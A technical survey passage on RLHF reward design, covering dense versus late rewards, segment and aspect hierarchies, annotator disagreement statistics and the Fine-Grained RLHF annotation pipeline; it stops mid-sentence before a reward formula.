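# Hierarchical and Fine-Grained Reward Models for Sparse and Inconsistent Human Feedback

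## Why a single score for a long response is a weak training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its output. The model first learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text, which makes it fluent. Users want more than fluency, but nobody can write a formula for "helpful" or "well explained" that a computer could maximise. People can usually pick the better of two answers, though. RLHF uses many such choices to build a second model that scores any answer, and then adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher.

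A standard reward model gives the whole answer one score, regardless of its length. Many researchers now try to replace or supplement that score with finer ones, such as scores for individual sentences or for specific qualities like factual accuracy, which can add information the single score leaves out.

### From human choices to a reward

In reinforcement learning, the language model being trained is called the *policy*. The policy produces several different responses to each prompt by sampling, which means drawing each next token (a word or a piece of one) at random from its own probabilities. Human annotators then compare two responses and choose the one they prefer. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (Xiao and Zhu, 2026) lists ratings on a scale and full rankings as alternatives. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes the practical advantages of comparisons.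 Annotators only have to order the responses, not score them exactly, and a ranking of N responses yields N(N−1)/2 pairs, so four responses give six training examples.

The *reward model* learns from these pairs. It is usually a pre-trained language model with a new final layer, which turns the model's internal representation of the prompt and response into a single number, r. Its training rests on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for the outcome of paired contests. If the preferred response has score $r_w$ and the rejected one $r_l$, the formula gives the probability of the human choice as

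$$P(w \succ l) = \sigma(r_w - r_l), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The loss for one comparison is $-\log \sigma(r_w - r_l)$. When the two scores are equal, the probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the preferred response scores 2 points higher, the loss drops to 0.13, and if it scores 2 points lower, the loss is 2.13. Training lowers the average loss over all the comparisons. The loss depends only on the difference between scores, so adding 5 to every score would not change it. A reward of 0.4 therefore has meaning only relative to the scores of other responses.

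With the reward model fixed, the policy generates fresh responses and training pushes their scores up. The objective has a second term:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\, r(x,y) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \,\right]$$

Here x is the prompt, y the response, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ a frozen reference model, usually a copy of the policy from before this stage. The KL penalty increases as the policy's output probabilities move away from those of the reference, and β sets its weight. The penalty is needed because the reward model is a stand-in for human judgment. Chaudhari and colleagues point out that annotators see a tiny share of all possible prompts and responses, and that the reward model often gives wrong scores to text unlike its training data. A policy that drifts far from the reference will produce such text. The usual update algorithm is proximal policy optimisation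 (PPO), which limits how far each step can move the policy.

### Eighty actions and one reward

Reinforcement learning treats writing a response as a series of decisions. The *state* is the prompt plus everything written so far, the *action* is the next token, and the new state is the old one with that token added to the end. The Llama models in Chaudhari and colleagues' example choose among 32,000 possible tokens at each step. The series ends when the policy produces an end marker or reaches a length limit.

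The reward model scores complete responses, so its number can arrive only at the end. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, write the standard arrangement as $r_t = R(x,y)$ when t is the last step T, and 0 otherwise. In practice the KL penalty also enters at every token, and the fuller formula in Zhang (2025), *Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications*, is

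$$R_t = -\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})} + \mathbb{1}(t = T)\, r(x,y).$$

So the policy gets a reward at every step, but until the last token that reward measures only distance from the reference model, not the quality of the text.

For example, a reward model might give 0.4 to an answer of four 20-token sentences, in which the third is false and the others are true and relevant. Apart from the KL penalty, the policy gets a reward of zero at each of the first 79 tokens and 0.4 at the last. The false sentence, at tokens 41 to 60, therefore gets the same zero reward per token as the two true sentences before it.

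In the simplest kind of policy update, each token's probability moves in proportion to the rewards that come after it, less a baseline. That sum is 0.4 for token 1, for token 50 and for token 80 alike. Suppose the baseline is the average score of other answers to the same prompt, and that average is 0.3. The *advantage*, the amount by which the answer beat expectations, is then +0.1 for every token, and the update makes all 80 more likely, the false 20 included. With an average of 0.5 the advantage is −0.1, and the update makes the 60 good tokens less likely along with the bad ones. (PPO usually adds a value model, which can make the advantage differ from token to token.)

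A single score does not identify the kind of fault or its location. An error-free answer might also get 0.4 because it covers only half the question, and so might four vague sentences that are hard to fault individually. The update would treat all of these responses the same way. Wu and colleagues write that feedback on the whole text does not show which aspects of it influenced the annotator.

The policy can still learn from a single score by comparing samples. Samples in which the third sentence is true will tend to score higher, so over many updates the false claim will become less probable. *Credit assignment*, working out which parts of a response raised or lowered the reward, then happens statistically. This requires many samples because the other 60 tokens also vary and add noise to every comparison.

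Some researchers don't model a response token by token. *RAPID* (2025), a method for training small models on maths and coding, treats the entire response as one action with one reward, a set-up called a contextual bandit. This removes the delay between action and reward, but the problem is still difficult because the policy must make a single choice among all possible texts. With a vocabulary of 32,000, there are about $10^{360}$ texts of 80 tokens.

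### Too few signals, or unreliable ones

*ALARM* (Lai, Wang and colleagues, 2024) attributes the weakness of human supervision in RLHF to sparsity and inconsistency. Papers often mention the two together, almost as one problem, but they are different. *Sparsity* concerns how many signals there are and when they arrive. A reward is sparse if it comes only at the end of a response, and dense if it comes at many points within it. *Inconsistency* concerns whether the signals can be trusted. It can come from *annotator disagreement*, when people give different verdicts on the same two responses, or from the reward model, which may score related inputs in incompatible ways.

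When people disagree about which answer is better, a single reward doesn't show why. Suppose ten people compare two answers and six prefer A. The Bradley–Terry loss is lowest when the model scores A higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The gap would be the same whether all ten found the choice close or six firmly wanted a full explanation and four just as firmly wanted a short one. Lai and colleagues give examples of the second kind of disagreement, such as concise versus comprehensive summaries and literary versus technical translation. Chaudhari and colleagues observe that a reward averaged over such people can be inconsistent with the preferences of every one of them.

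A developer could fix the inconsistency without fixing the sparsity. If fifty careful readers judged every pair and the reward model learned their verdicts perfectly, the 0.4 would be reliable, but the 79 rewards before it would still be zero.

Dividing a whole-response score among sentences gives the policy more signals but doesn't make them more reliable. If a score of 0.4 is split equally across four sentences, the policy receives 0.1 at the end of each one. But if a different group of annotators would have produced −0.4, all four signals have the wrong sign. *S2T-RLHF* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) argues that very fine division can make matters worse, because people judge claims and sentences, and a single token often has no meaning that anyone could like or dislike. Splitting a noisy whole-response score that finely can spread the reward model's local quirks through the update.

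One way to estimate the third sentence's share of the score is to replace the sentence, score the answer again and take the difference. If each score has an independent error of about 0.1, the difference has an error of about 0.14, while the effect of one sentence will often be smaller than that of the whole answer. The error can therefore be much larger relative to the effect being measured. But errors on two nearly identical texts are probably correlated, and the shared part cancels when the scores are subtracted, so the error may not grow.

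Some remedies could help with both faults. "Is this sentence false?" is a more concrete question than "which of these answers is better?", and Wu and colleagues found that their annotators agreed more on specific errors than on overall preferences. If a reward built from such labels works better, though, the improvement may come mainly from the question the annotators answered rather than from the timing of the reward.

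### Two kinds of hierarchy

"Hierarchical reward" has two meanings in this literature, and readers who confuse them will compare methods that have little in common.

Lai and colleagues use an *aspect hierarchy*, which places overall quality above separate aspects. They add an *aspect reward*, a score for one quality such as factuality, only when a response's overall reward is high enough. If the threshold were 0.6, the four-sentence answer with its 0.4 would receive only 0.4, whatever its factuality score. The aspect reward therefore refines the ordering only among answers that are already good.

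Chen and colleagues divide the overall reward for a response among its sentences, then divide each sentence's share among its tokens, so that the parts at each level add up to the whole above them. This *segment hierarchy* does not separate qualities such as factuality and relevance. A reward could be divided both by segment and by quality, but neither division provides the other.

### Three changes that finer rewards can make

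Finer rewards can differ from the single score in three ways. Papers often introduce two or three of them together, which makes it hard to know what produced an improvement. The running example keeps them apart:

| Change | What the policy receives for the four-sentence answer | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier placement | 0.1 after each sentence | The total, 0.4, and the human judgments behind it |
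| New information | One score at token 80, lowered because a fact-checker found the error in sentence three | The timing, and the single number |
| Division by aspect | Relevance +0.3, completeness +0.3, factuality −0.2, all at token 80 | The timing, and the total of 0.4 |

*Reward redistribution* only moves the reward earlier in the text. In Zhang's example, a film review, the standard arrangement gives every token zero until the end, when it gives +10. Zhang's method spreads that total over the text and gives the word "moving" +4.0. This adds no new information from annotators. The shares come from running the same reward model on many versions of the text with parts blanked out, so they reveal more of what the model has already learned, including its mistakes.

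An experiment by Wu and colleagues gives fairly clean evidence that the placement of rewards can matter by itself. They trained GPT-2, an early language model, to continue provocative prompts without toxic language. The overall reward was 1 minus the toxicity score that an automatic classifier gave the finished text. The dense version gave a reward after every sentence, equal to the fall in toxicity since the previous sentence. These rewards add up to the overall reward apart from a constant, so the two versions rank finished texts identically and differ only in timing. The policy trained with the dense reward reached a toxicity of 0.081, against 0.130 with the overall reward, and did so in fewer training steps. It also wrote more fluently by the usual measure. The texts were at most 48 tokens long, and a single classifier defined the goal, so the experiment did not test the effect of disagreement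 between people.

Splitting a reward by aspect is separate from choosing which tokens receive each part, as *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (2026) shows. When several rewards are each spread evenly over a response, every token receives the sum of their advantages. Most of the credit on a given token then comes from rewards unrelated to it, and that share grows with each reward added. In the table's last row, the three true sentences receive the same −0.2 for factuality as the false one. The paper compares two methods that compute the same advantage for each reward and differ only in which tokens receive it. The method that sends each reward to its relevant tokens had the better average on all three tasks and all six models, which suggests that splitting rewards by aspect without targeting them misses much of the benefit.

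Wu and colleagues' other experiment, on long answers to factual questions, makes all three changes together. Annotators added information by marking errors that an overall comparison would not have recorded. Separate reward models scored relevance, factuality and completeness. The policy received relevance and factuality scores at points within the answer, and the completeness score at the end, because completeness can't be judged from half an answer. The resulting policy beat one trained on overall preferences in every error category, but the experiment does not show which of the changes caused the improvement.

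### The case for a late reward

The single late score is crude but has worked very well, and Xiao and Zhu offer an explanation. The update at each token depends on the sum of rewards from there to the end, so a reward on the last token reaches all the earlier ones. A value model makes this signal more precise by predicting the final score from the unfinished text. If its prediction falls from 0.7 to 0.4 while the policy writes a 20-token sentence, the update penalizes those 20 tokens even though the reward comes later. Xiao and Zhu add that the worth of a phrase often depends on the text around it, and that a judgment on the finished response is therefore "typically very informative and accurate". It is hard to dispute that context matters, but Lai and colleagues deny that such judgments are accurate for long and complex answers.

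In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove that learning from total rewards is statistically no harder than learning from step-by-step rewards, up to factors that grow polynomially with the number of steps. In the proof, they fit a reward for each step so that the steps of every recorded response add up to its known total, then train on the fitted values. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of responses. They extend the result to pairwise preferences and conclude that any practical gap between learning from total rewards and learning from step-by-step rewards likely comes from the algorithms.

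The theorem has conditions and limits that matter for RLHF. The factor for length is the number of steps to the power 3/2, or about 716 for 80 tokens, though this is an upper bound and the real factor may be smaller. The recorded data must also cover the situations that the new policy will reach. In text generation, the state is the entire preceding text, so the last state and action together identify the whole response, and covering the situations amounts to covering complete responses. Step-by-step learning has the same requirement, so the comparison between the two still holds, but neither looks easy. The extension to preferences also assumes that one true reward function generated all the choices, which is false when two groups of annotators want different things.

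The late reward has firmer support in experiments on reasoning problems, because a checker can confirm the final answer. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) reports 1,668 training runs on six models with group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares several responses to one prompt and gives every token of a response the same credit. The paper compares this with a dense reward that scored each step by sampling continuations from it. The continuations made up 91% of all generated tokens. On one small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, the dense reward was ahead after equal numbers of updates, but it finished 14.3 percentage points behind with equal numbers of generated tokens and 7.8 points behind with equal training time. None of four dense variants beat plain GRPO with equal training time. A learned reward model that scores sentences in one pass would need far less compute,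 so the result is mainly evidence against dense rewards that depend on heavy sampling.

On some problems, the policy also can't learn from a reward that comes only at the end. In *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching*, Fu, Frans and colleagues (2026) trained on extremely hard maths questions and found that final-answer rewards led to no progress, while rewards for segments, derived from one reference solution per question, led to improvement. If every attempt fails, every attempt gets the same score, and there is no difference to learn from. RLHF is less exposed to this problem, since a reward model gives even poor answers somewhat different scores, but those scores are less reliable than a maths checker's. The checker is right about the final answer almost by definition, whereas the 0.4 in the running example is an estimate fitted to the choices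 of people who may not have agreed.

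## Measuring how inconsistent the human feedback is

To measure how often annotators disagree, a developer needs at least two people to judge the same pairs of answers independently. Many preference datasets skip this *double annotation*, probably because judging an old pair again costs as much as judging a new one. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) lists one annotator per prompt for both HH-RLHF (169,352 comparisons) and PRISM (27,172). A developer doesn't have to double-annotate every pair, because a random sample of 400 gives the agreement rate to within about 5 percentage points.

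### Raw agreement and agreement beyond chance

*Raw agreement* is the share of cases in which two annotators give the same verdict. It is easy to overrate, since two people tossing coins would agree half the time. Chance-corrected measures subtract that lucky agreement. The most common is kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected from random verdicts with the same overall frequencies. Perfect agreement gives 1, chance-level agreement gives 0, and a negative value means that people agree less often than they would by chance.

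*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (Lv, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found 71.4% raw agreement among experts who compared 5,651 pairs of machine-written research reports, with at least three experts per pair. With two options chosen about equally often, chance agreement $p_e$ is 0.5, so κ is 0.214/0.5, or 0.43. The correction for chance is larger when one verdict dominates. If two annotators each call 90% of answers safe, they will agree on 82% by chance, and a raw agreement of 85% gives a κ of only 0.17.

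Cohen's κ measures agreement between two annotators, and Fleiss' κ handles more than two. For ratings on a scale, quadratic-weighted κ weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so a gap of four points counts sixteen times as much as a gap of one. Krippendorff's α can also take the size of a gap into account, and the intraclass correlation (ICC) compares the variation between answers with the variation between raters. Values from different measures aren't directly comparable, so a difference of 0.1 between two datasets may mean nothing if each reports a different measure.

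### How much people disagree

Published datasets often contain only the annotators' combined label. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (*Diverging Preferences*, 2024) obtained the individual verdicts behind two such datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, and counted the pairs on which annotators preferred different answers, leaving out pairs where everyone was neutral or had only a slight preference. More recent studies cover specialized subjects. In *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), three people compared replies in dementia-care conversations. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, 2026) had three psychiatrists rate 360 answers to mental-health prompts. By contrast, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (*HelpSteer3-Preference*, 2025) report very high agreement on a general dataset of over 40,000 comparisons.

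| Material | Annotators per item | Agreement | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, general prompts | 4 | 39% of pairs divided; weighted κ 0.27 | Zhang and colleagues |
| HelpSteer2, general prompts, before filtering | 3 to 5 | 24% of pairs divided; weighted κ 0.39 | Zhang and colleagues |
| Research reports | At least 3 experts | 71.4% raw; Fleiss' κ 0.43 | Lv and colleagues |
| Dementia-care dialogue | 3 | Fleiss' κ 0.52; α 0.59 | *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* |
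| Mental-health answers | 3 psychiatrists | ICC 0.09 to 0.30 | Jafari and colleagues |
| HelpSteer3-Preference, after filtering | 3 kept out of 3 to 5 | Weighted κ 0.89 | Wang and colleagues |

The last row is so high partly because of how the team filtered the data. They collected three to five ratings per pair, kept the three closest to each other, and dropped the pair if even those were far apart. With only two options, at least three of any five ratings must match, so this procedure would produce perfect agreement even if five annotators chose at random. HelpSteer3-Preference uses a six-point scale of preference strength, which reduces this effect but doesn't eliminate it. The 0.89 therefore measures the consistency of the labels that were kept, not how often people disagree, and the reward model gets few examples of the questions they disagree on.

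Agreement also depends on the quality that people judge. In early annotations for *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), weighted κ was 0.47 for correctness and 0.17 for coherence. Nearly all the answers were coherent, with an average of 3.64 out of 4 in the final data, and κ tends to be low when there is so little variation to agree about. (How often an aspect and the overall score favour different answers is a separate quantity, the aspect–overall disagreement rate.)

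### Slips, hard comparisons and differences in taste

A κ of 0.43 doesn't show why annotators disagreed. Some click the wrong button or stop reading. Some read carefully but can't remember two long reports well enough to compare them. Others understand both answers but want different things.

Asking the same person twice helps to separate these causes, because someone with a settled preference should answer the same way both times. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, checked this in PRISM and in PluriHarms, a set of harm ratings from 0 to 100. Of 683 near-identical pairs in PRISM, each rated by a single person, 20% got scores at least 15 points apart. One annotator rated a greeting and its routine reply 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. When two PluriHarms prompts had the same meaning in different words, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed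 by more than 30 points.

In 44 of the PRISM cases, an annotator had given conflicting scores to identical text. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that 25 of these reflected no plausible preference and 14 reflected preferences the annotator had formed on the spot. They attributed only four to failures such as careless reading. The sample is small and contains only inconsistent ratings, so it illustrates the kinds of instability better than it measures how common each one is.

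Repeat ratings also don't show when annotators interpret a question differently. If one annotator always takes "helpful" to mean informative and another always takes it to mean emotionally supportive, each will give consistent ratings, but they will still disagree with each other. The developer then needs to ask a clearer question, and measuring consistency won't show how to word it.

To study why people disagree, Zhang and colleagues read pairs of answers that had divided annotators and assigned each pair one or more causes. Length was a cause in 38% of the MultiPref pairs and 44% of the HelpSteer2 pairs. Prompts with two valid readings were a cause in about a fifth of the pairs in each dataset, and mistakes in the answers were a cause in 14% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs. They conclude that most disagreement comes from individual taste rather than annotator error.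 The percentages are rough, since they come from 50 pairs per dataset and the researchers' own agreement on the causes was only about κ = 0.59. A difference in length between two answers also doesn't prove that length decided anyone's vote.

The psychiatrists' interviews are more direct evidence. One approach put safety first, another put keeping the person engaged first, and a third gave more weight to culture. The raters disagreed most about answers on suicide and self-harm, and on one of the eight rating factors α was −0.20. The gaps reached 1.69 points on a five-point scale, though some may only mean that one rater was stricter. A constant difference in strictness would cancel in a pairwise comparison, because the same person judges both answers, but incompatible clinical aims would not. Three raters are too few to show how common each view is among psychiatrists.

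### What random errors do to the reward

Random slips are the easiest case to calculate. Suppose that among pairs of a certain kind, answer A is truly better in a share p, and each label has an independent chance ε of naming the wrong answer. A label favours A when A is better and the label is right, or when B is better and the label is wrong:

$$p' = p(1-\varepsilon) + (1-p)\varepsilon = (1-2\varepsilon)p + \varepsilon.$$

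With p = 0.9 and ε = 0.25, the observed share is 0.70. The reward gap that best fits the labels under the Bradley–Terry model is the log-odds, ln(p/(1−p)), which falls from 2.20 to 0.85. A is still ahead, as it is for any ε below 0.5, but establishing its lead with the same confidence takes about nine times as many comparisons. In policy training, the KL penalty is also larger relative to the smaller gap. Strong preferences shrink the most. Even if A were better every time, the gap would be only 1.10.

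A majority of three independent votes is wrong only if at least two of them are wrong:

$$3\varepsilon^2(1-\varepsilon) + \varepsilon^3 = 0.156.$$

So the error rate falls from 25% to 15.6%, and the reward gap recovers to 1.24. Five votes would reduce the error rate to 10.4%. But repeated votes may not be the best use of money. In this simple model, 3,000 single votes on different pairs give a more precise estimate of A's lead than three votes on each of 1,000 pairs, provided that new pairs cost nothing to generate. Repeated votes are more useful in a test set, where each label has to be right.

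The same model can be used to estimate the error rate, ε, from agreement. If the two options are equally common, κ equals (1−2ε)², so the κ of 0.43 for research reports would imply that about 17% of individual verdicts were wrong. But that assumes every disagreement came from independent errors, and some of the experts surely had different priorities.

### Errors that people share

Extra votes help much less when people make the same mistakes. Suppose that in 20% of pairs a fluent falsehood fools everyone, and that in the other 80% each person errs independently 6.25% of the time. The individual error rate is again 25%, but a majority of three is wrong in 20.9% of cases, compared with 15.6% if all errors were independent. No number of votes can bring the error rate below 20%.

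Shared errors also raise agreement between annotators without making their labels more accurate. Two annotators with independent 25% errors agree on 62.5% of pairs, for a κ of 0.25. Two annotators with the mixture above agree on 90.6%, for a κ of 0.81. *TaP* (2025) reports nearly 80% agreement among people on 300 samples and over 90% among language models doing the same task. The models may agree more because they are more accurate or because they share more errors.

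*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, lists two biases that annotators probably share: longer answers look more helpful to them, and they prefer fluent wrong answers. A developer can test for a suspected bias by labelling the trait separately and checking whether it predicts the votes. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) did this for agreement with the user, using the English part of Zhang, Milli and colleagues' Community Alignment dataset. The chosen answer agreed with the user more than the alternative did in 16.5% of 9,432 comparisons and less in 15.7%, so the annotators showed almost no shared preference for agreement.

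Inconsistent annotators' ratings can lean in one direction. In PluriHarms, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the less consistent half of annotators gave harm ratings 13 points lower on average. Removing highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Part of the rating difference may be a ceiling effect, since someone who rates everything 100 is perfectly consistent. Either way, adding more annotators from the same pool would not remove the skew, and whether filtering out inconsistent annotators gives a better reward model is untested.

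When people disagree because their tastes differ, majority voting makes the reward represent their preferences less accurately. In the earlier example, where six people in ten prefer A, the reward gap is 0.41. Replacing individual votes with the majority of 25 people makes A the winner about 85% of the time and raises the gap to 1.70, so the reward model learns a strong preference that the population doesn't have. Zhang and colleagues found a similar effect in a reward model they trained on combined HelpSteer2 ratings. Its average score gap was 1.57 where annotators agreed and 1.34 where they had strong, opposite preferences.

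### Judging a long text in smaller units

Long texts add a difficulty that is expensive to address with more votes. *LongEval* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people agree more when they judge a text piece by piece. The 120 summaries in the study averaged a little over 200 words and covered science-fiction stories and biomedical articles. People judged their faithfulness, meaning whether the source document supports the summary's claims.

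In the coarse method, three annotators each rated a whole summary. In the fine method, three annotators marked each unit, often a single clause, as supported or unsupported, and the summary's score was the share of supported units. On a 100-point scale, the average standard deviation between annotators fell from 18.5 to 6.8 for the stories and from 11.8 to 7.3 for the articles. It fell less, from 11.7 to 9.3, for article summaries by models prevented from copying long phrases. Both methods ranked the summarization systems in the same order, but the fine scores gave more precise estimates.

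Checking every clause is slow, so the team also tried scoring a random half of each summary. The resulting ranking of summaries was close to the ranking from full scoring (a Kendall correlation of 0.78 to 0.89, where 1 is an identical order), but the spread between annotators rose by 30–40%. Highlighting the relevant source sentences to save time made almost no difference overall.

The smaller spread is only limited evidence that the feedback is more consistent. The coarse ratings for the stories came from an earlier study with different annotators, so the difference may be partly due to the people rather than the method. An average over many units also varies less than the individual judgments. If each yes-or-no judgment had a 25% chance of error, the score over 20 units would vary by only about 10 points. That is good enough for comparing summaries, but a segment reward uses the individual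 judgments, a quarter of which would be wrong.

In Krishna and colleagues' unit-level test, annotators looking for planted errors were right 93% of the time without highlights, with a Fleiss' κ of 0.71. But planted errors, such as a swapped name, may be easier to spot than a model's own mistakes. The study also gave every clause equal weight and covered only faithfulness, not coherence or completeness, which depend on the whole text. The agreement that Wu and colleagues measured on span-level labels for answers to questions is more relevant to RLHF.

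### When the reward model is the inconsistent one

Better labels don't guarantee a consistent reward model. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested reward models for consistency in *The Trickle-Down Impact of Reward (In-)consistency on RLHF*, using pairs of prompts that look alike but need different answers. In one pair, the first prompt asks for the primary colours in subtractive colour models and the second asks for those in additive models. A consistent reward model should score the first prompt's answer above the second's when both are given in response to the first prompt, which the researchers call response consistency. It should also score an answer higher under its own prompt than under the other one, which they call instruction consistency.

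Reward models built on LLaMA-7B passed 53.6% of the response tests and 49.4% of the instruction tests, where guessing would give 50%. The human baseline, a majority vote of three of the researchers on 100 items, was 82.8% and 81.7%. On ordinary test pairs, the same reward models were 75.6% accurate. Each of those pairs contains two answers to the same question, so a reward model can probably do well by recognizing good writing without checking that the answer fits the prompt.

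The instruction score is less of a problem than it seems, because Bradley–Terry training never compares scores across prompts. For HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues point out that adding to the reward any amount that depends only on the prompt produces an equivalent one. This reasoning does not apply to the low response score.

Shen and colleagues then trained one policy with a standard reward model and another with a reward model that had been trained on contrasting prompts. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades answers from 1 to 10, the second policy scored 3.89 against the first's 3.44 on single questions, and 3.18 against 2.39 on longer conversations. On StackExchange questions, human ratings of usefulness were also higher for the second policy (57.8% against 50.9%), but factuality was nearly the same (50.0% against 49.1%). The results suggest that a reward model's inconsistency affects the policy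 trained with it, but the contrasting prompts were also new training data, which could have helped in other ways. Both policies were weak by current standards, so the size of the effect may differ for stronger ones.

### Choosing a remedy

Adding more votes works well when errors are independent and fairly rare. A developer can save money by adding votes only where they're needed. For HelpSteer2, three people rated each answer, and two more rated it if the helpfulness ratings were more than two points apart, for an average of 3.41 annotators per answer.

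If annotators are consistent with themselves but interpret the question differently from one another, the criteria need work. In HelpSteer2, clearer guidelines for difficult cases, extra annotators and quality checks together raised weighted κ for helpfulness from 0.47 to 0.71, and dropping the remaining large disagreements raised it to 0.79. The team discarded about half of all annotations in the process, so the gain isn't due to the guidelines alone. Clear criteria may also reduce shared bias. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), only 5.9% of annotators' written reasons mentioned style and 1.4% mentioned flattery or similar factors, which the paper attributes to its instructions to focus on substance. However, people don't always know or admit what swayed them. Even clear criteria don't guarantee agreement, since the psychiatrists had a calibrated rubric and still disagreed.

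Labeling smaller units of an answer is worth trying when people agree on short answers but not on long ones, and when they can check the quality in question without reading the whole answer. Before using the labels as segment rewards, a developer should measure agreement on the individual units as well as on their average.

When disagreement between people is stable, the reward model should represent it. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models to predict a distribution of scores instead of one number. These models were better at distinguishing pairs people disagreed on from pairs they agreed on, improving AUROC by 0.16 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). *Hidden Consensus* (2026) points to methods such as MaxMin-RLHF, which trains the policy for the group it serves worst, but warns that a method can account for diversity and still collapse several acceptable answers into one target.

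Modelling several groups also requires answers that they would judge differently. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found that they differed widely in the values they wanted answers to express. Answers from 21 language models were much more uniform. Only 15% of sets of four sampled answers included one with traditional values. Asking a model to write four answers with diverse values raised that to 60%, and fine-tuning on such sets taught models preferences they had failed to learn from ordinary samples.

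## Collecting feedback on parts of a response

A developer can find out where an answer went wrong by asking annotators to highlight the faulty passages and name each fault. In 2023, Wu and colleagues developed a full procedure for this, from the annotation instructions to the trained policy, called Fine-Grained RLHF. They tested it on GPT-2 large and T5-large, which have fewer than a billion parameters each, so the gains may differ in size on current models. Lai and colleagues reused the reward models, and *Merge and Guide* (2025), a method for balancing several objectives in one language model, uses both the reward models and the data.

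### Marking the errors

The questions come from ASQA, a collection of ambiguous factual questions. For example, "Who was the prime minister of Canada in 1920?" has two answers because the office changed hands that year. The policy has to write an answer of several sentences from Wikipedia passages supplied with each question. Wu and colleagues first trained T5-large on 1,000 human-written answers. They then sampled one answer from it for each of 3,353 other questions and paid crowdworkers to mark the errors. They released the resulting dataset, QA-Feedback, in June 2023.

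The worker highlights the shortest possible span for each error and labels it as irrelevant, repetitive, incoherent, contradicted by the passages or unsupported by them. Wu and colleagues merged the first three types into a relevance category and the other two into a factuality category. For the last category, completeness, which applies only to the whole answer, the worker points to passage sentences with information the answer should have included. Finally, the worker rewrites the answer to fix everything marked.

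Workers give each span only one label, and they mark a sentence that is both off-topic and false as irrelevant. This saves time but leaves some false statements out of the factual error count, so the split among the marked spans (76% relevance errors, 24% factual errors) probably understates how often the policy made false statements. Three quarters of the answers were incomplete.

Two workers independently marked the same 300 examples. They seldom highlighted exactly the same words, but agreement was much better when Wu and colleagues converted the highlights to larger units. The workers agreed 83% of the time on whether a sub-sentence (a stretch of text between commas or semicolons) had a relevance error, 92% on whether a sentence had a factual error, and 85% on whether the whole response was complete. Wu and colleagues therefore used the sub-sentence as the unit for relevance, the sentence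 for factuality and the whole response for completeness.

Those percentages are raw, but they can be roughly corrected for chance using the error rates in the data. About 48% of sub-sentences in the training data have a relevance error, so 83% agreement corresponds to a κ of about 0.66. For completeness, 75% of answers are incomplete, so chance agreement is 62.5% and κ comes to 0.60. For factuality, 32% of the labelled sentences contain an error, which would put κ near 0.8. The true figure is probably lower, because the 32% leaves out sentences whose only fault was irrelevance, and including them would lower the error rate and raise chance agreement. All three estimates are still higher than the κ values for overall preferences on general prompts in MultiPref and HelpSteer2 before filtering.

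Workers took about six minutes per question to mark errors, the same as to give preferences, and earned about $1.65 for either task. That comes to roughly 285 hours and $4,700 for the 2,853 training questions. Writing a good answer from scratch takes about 15 minutes. In six minutes, however, a worker either marks and corrects one answer or compares four answers in all six possible pairs, so for the same money the preference data covers four times as many answers, in less detail.

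The workers were also unusually well prepared. Wu and colleagues chose 15 of them from about 70 submissions to a five-question test, monitored their work and showed them a human-written answer to each question. They say a developer wouldn't normally need these reference answers, and that they supplied them to make the comparison with human-written training data fair. Without them, workers might take longer and agree with each other less.

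### Turning the marks into rewards

Wu and colleagues trained a separate reward model for each category, all based on Longformer, a language model that can process long inputs. The relevance model takes the question and the answer as input, with a separator before every sub-sentence. At each separator, it predicts whether the next sub-sentence contains a relevance error and returns −1 if it predicts an error and +1 otherwise. To prepare the training labels, the team dropped marked spans shorter than five words, most of which were trivial or came from very strict workers. They then labeled any sub-sentence that overlapped a remaining span as an error.

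The factuality model does the same for whole sentences, and it also takes the passages as input. Its training skips sentences in which workers marked only a relevance error, since nobody had checked the facts there. Treating those sentences as correct would have trained the model to classify some false statements as true.

The team derived completeness comparisons from the workers' corrections, since nobody had compared answers for completeness directly. They matched each sub-sentence of a corrected answer to the passage sentence it most resembled, and did the same for four new answers from the policy. An answer counted as more complete if it used more of the passage sentences matched to the corrected answer. This produced 6,821 pairs for an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model. The method depends on the policy copying heavily from the passages, which it did, and over 90% of the matches were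 right in a manual check of 50.

On the development set, the relevance model classified 69.6% of sub-sentences correctly. The factuality model classified 77.8% of sentences correctly, but a model that always predicted "no error" would be right about 68% of the time if the development set resembles the training data. The completeness model ordered 70.9% of pairs correctly, compared with 57.2% for a reward model trained on the overall preferences. Wu and colleagues say this gap supports their view that overall judgments of long answers are more ambiguous. That is plausible, but the completeness labels come from a fixed matching rule, which is probably easier to learn than people's votes.

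All the scores enter one formula for the reward at token t:

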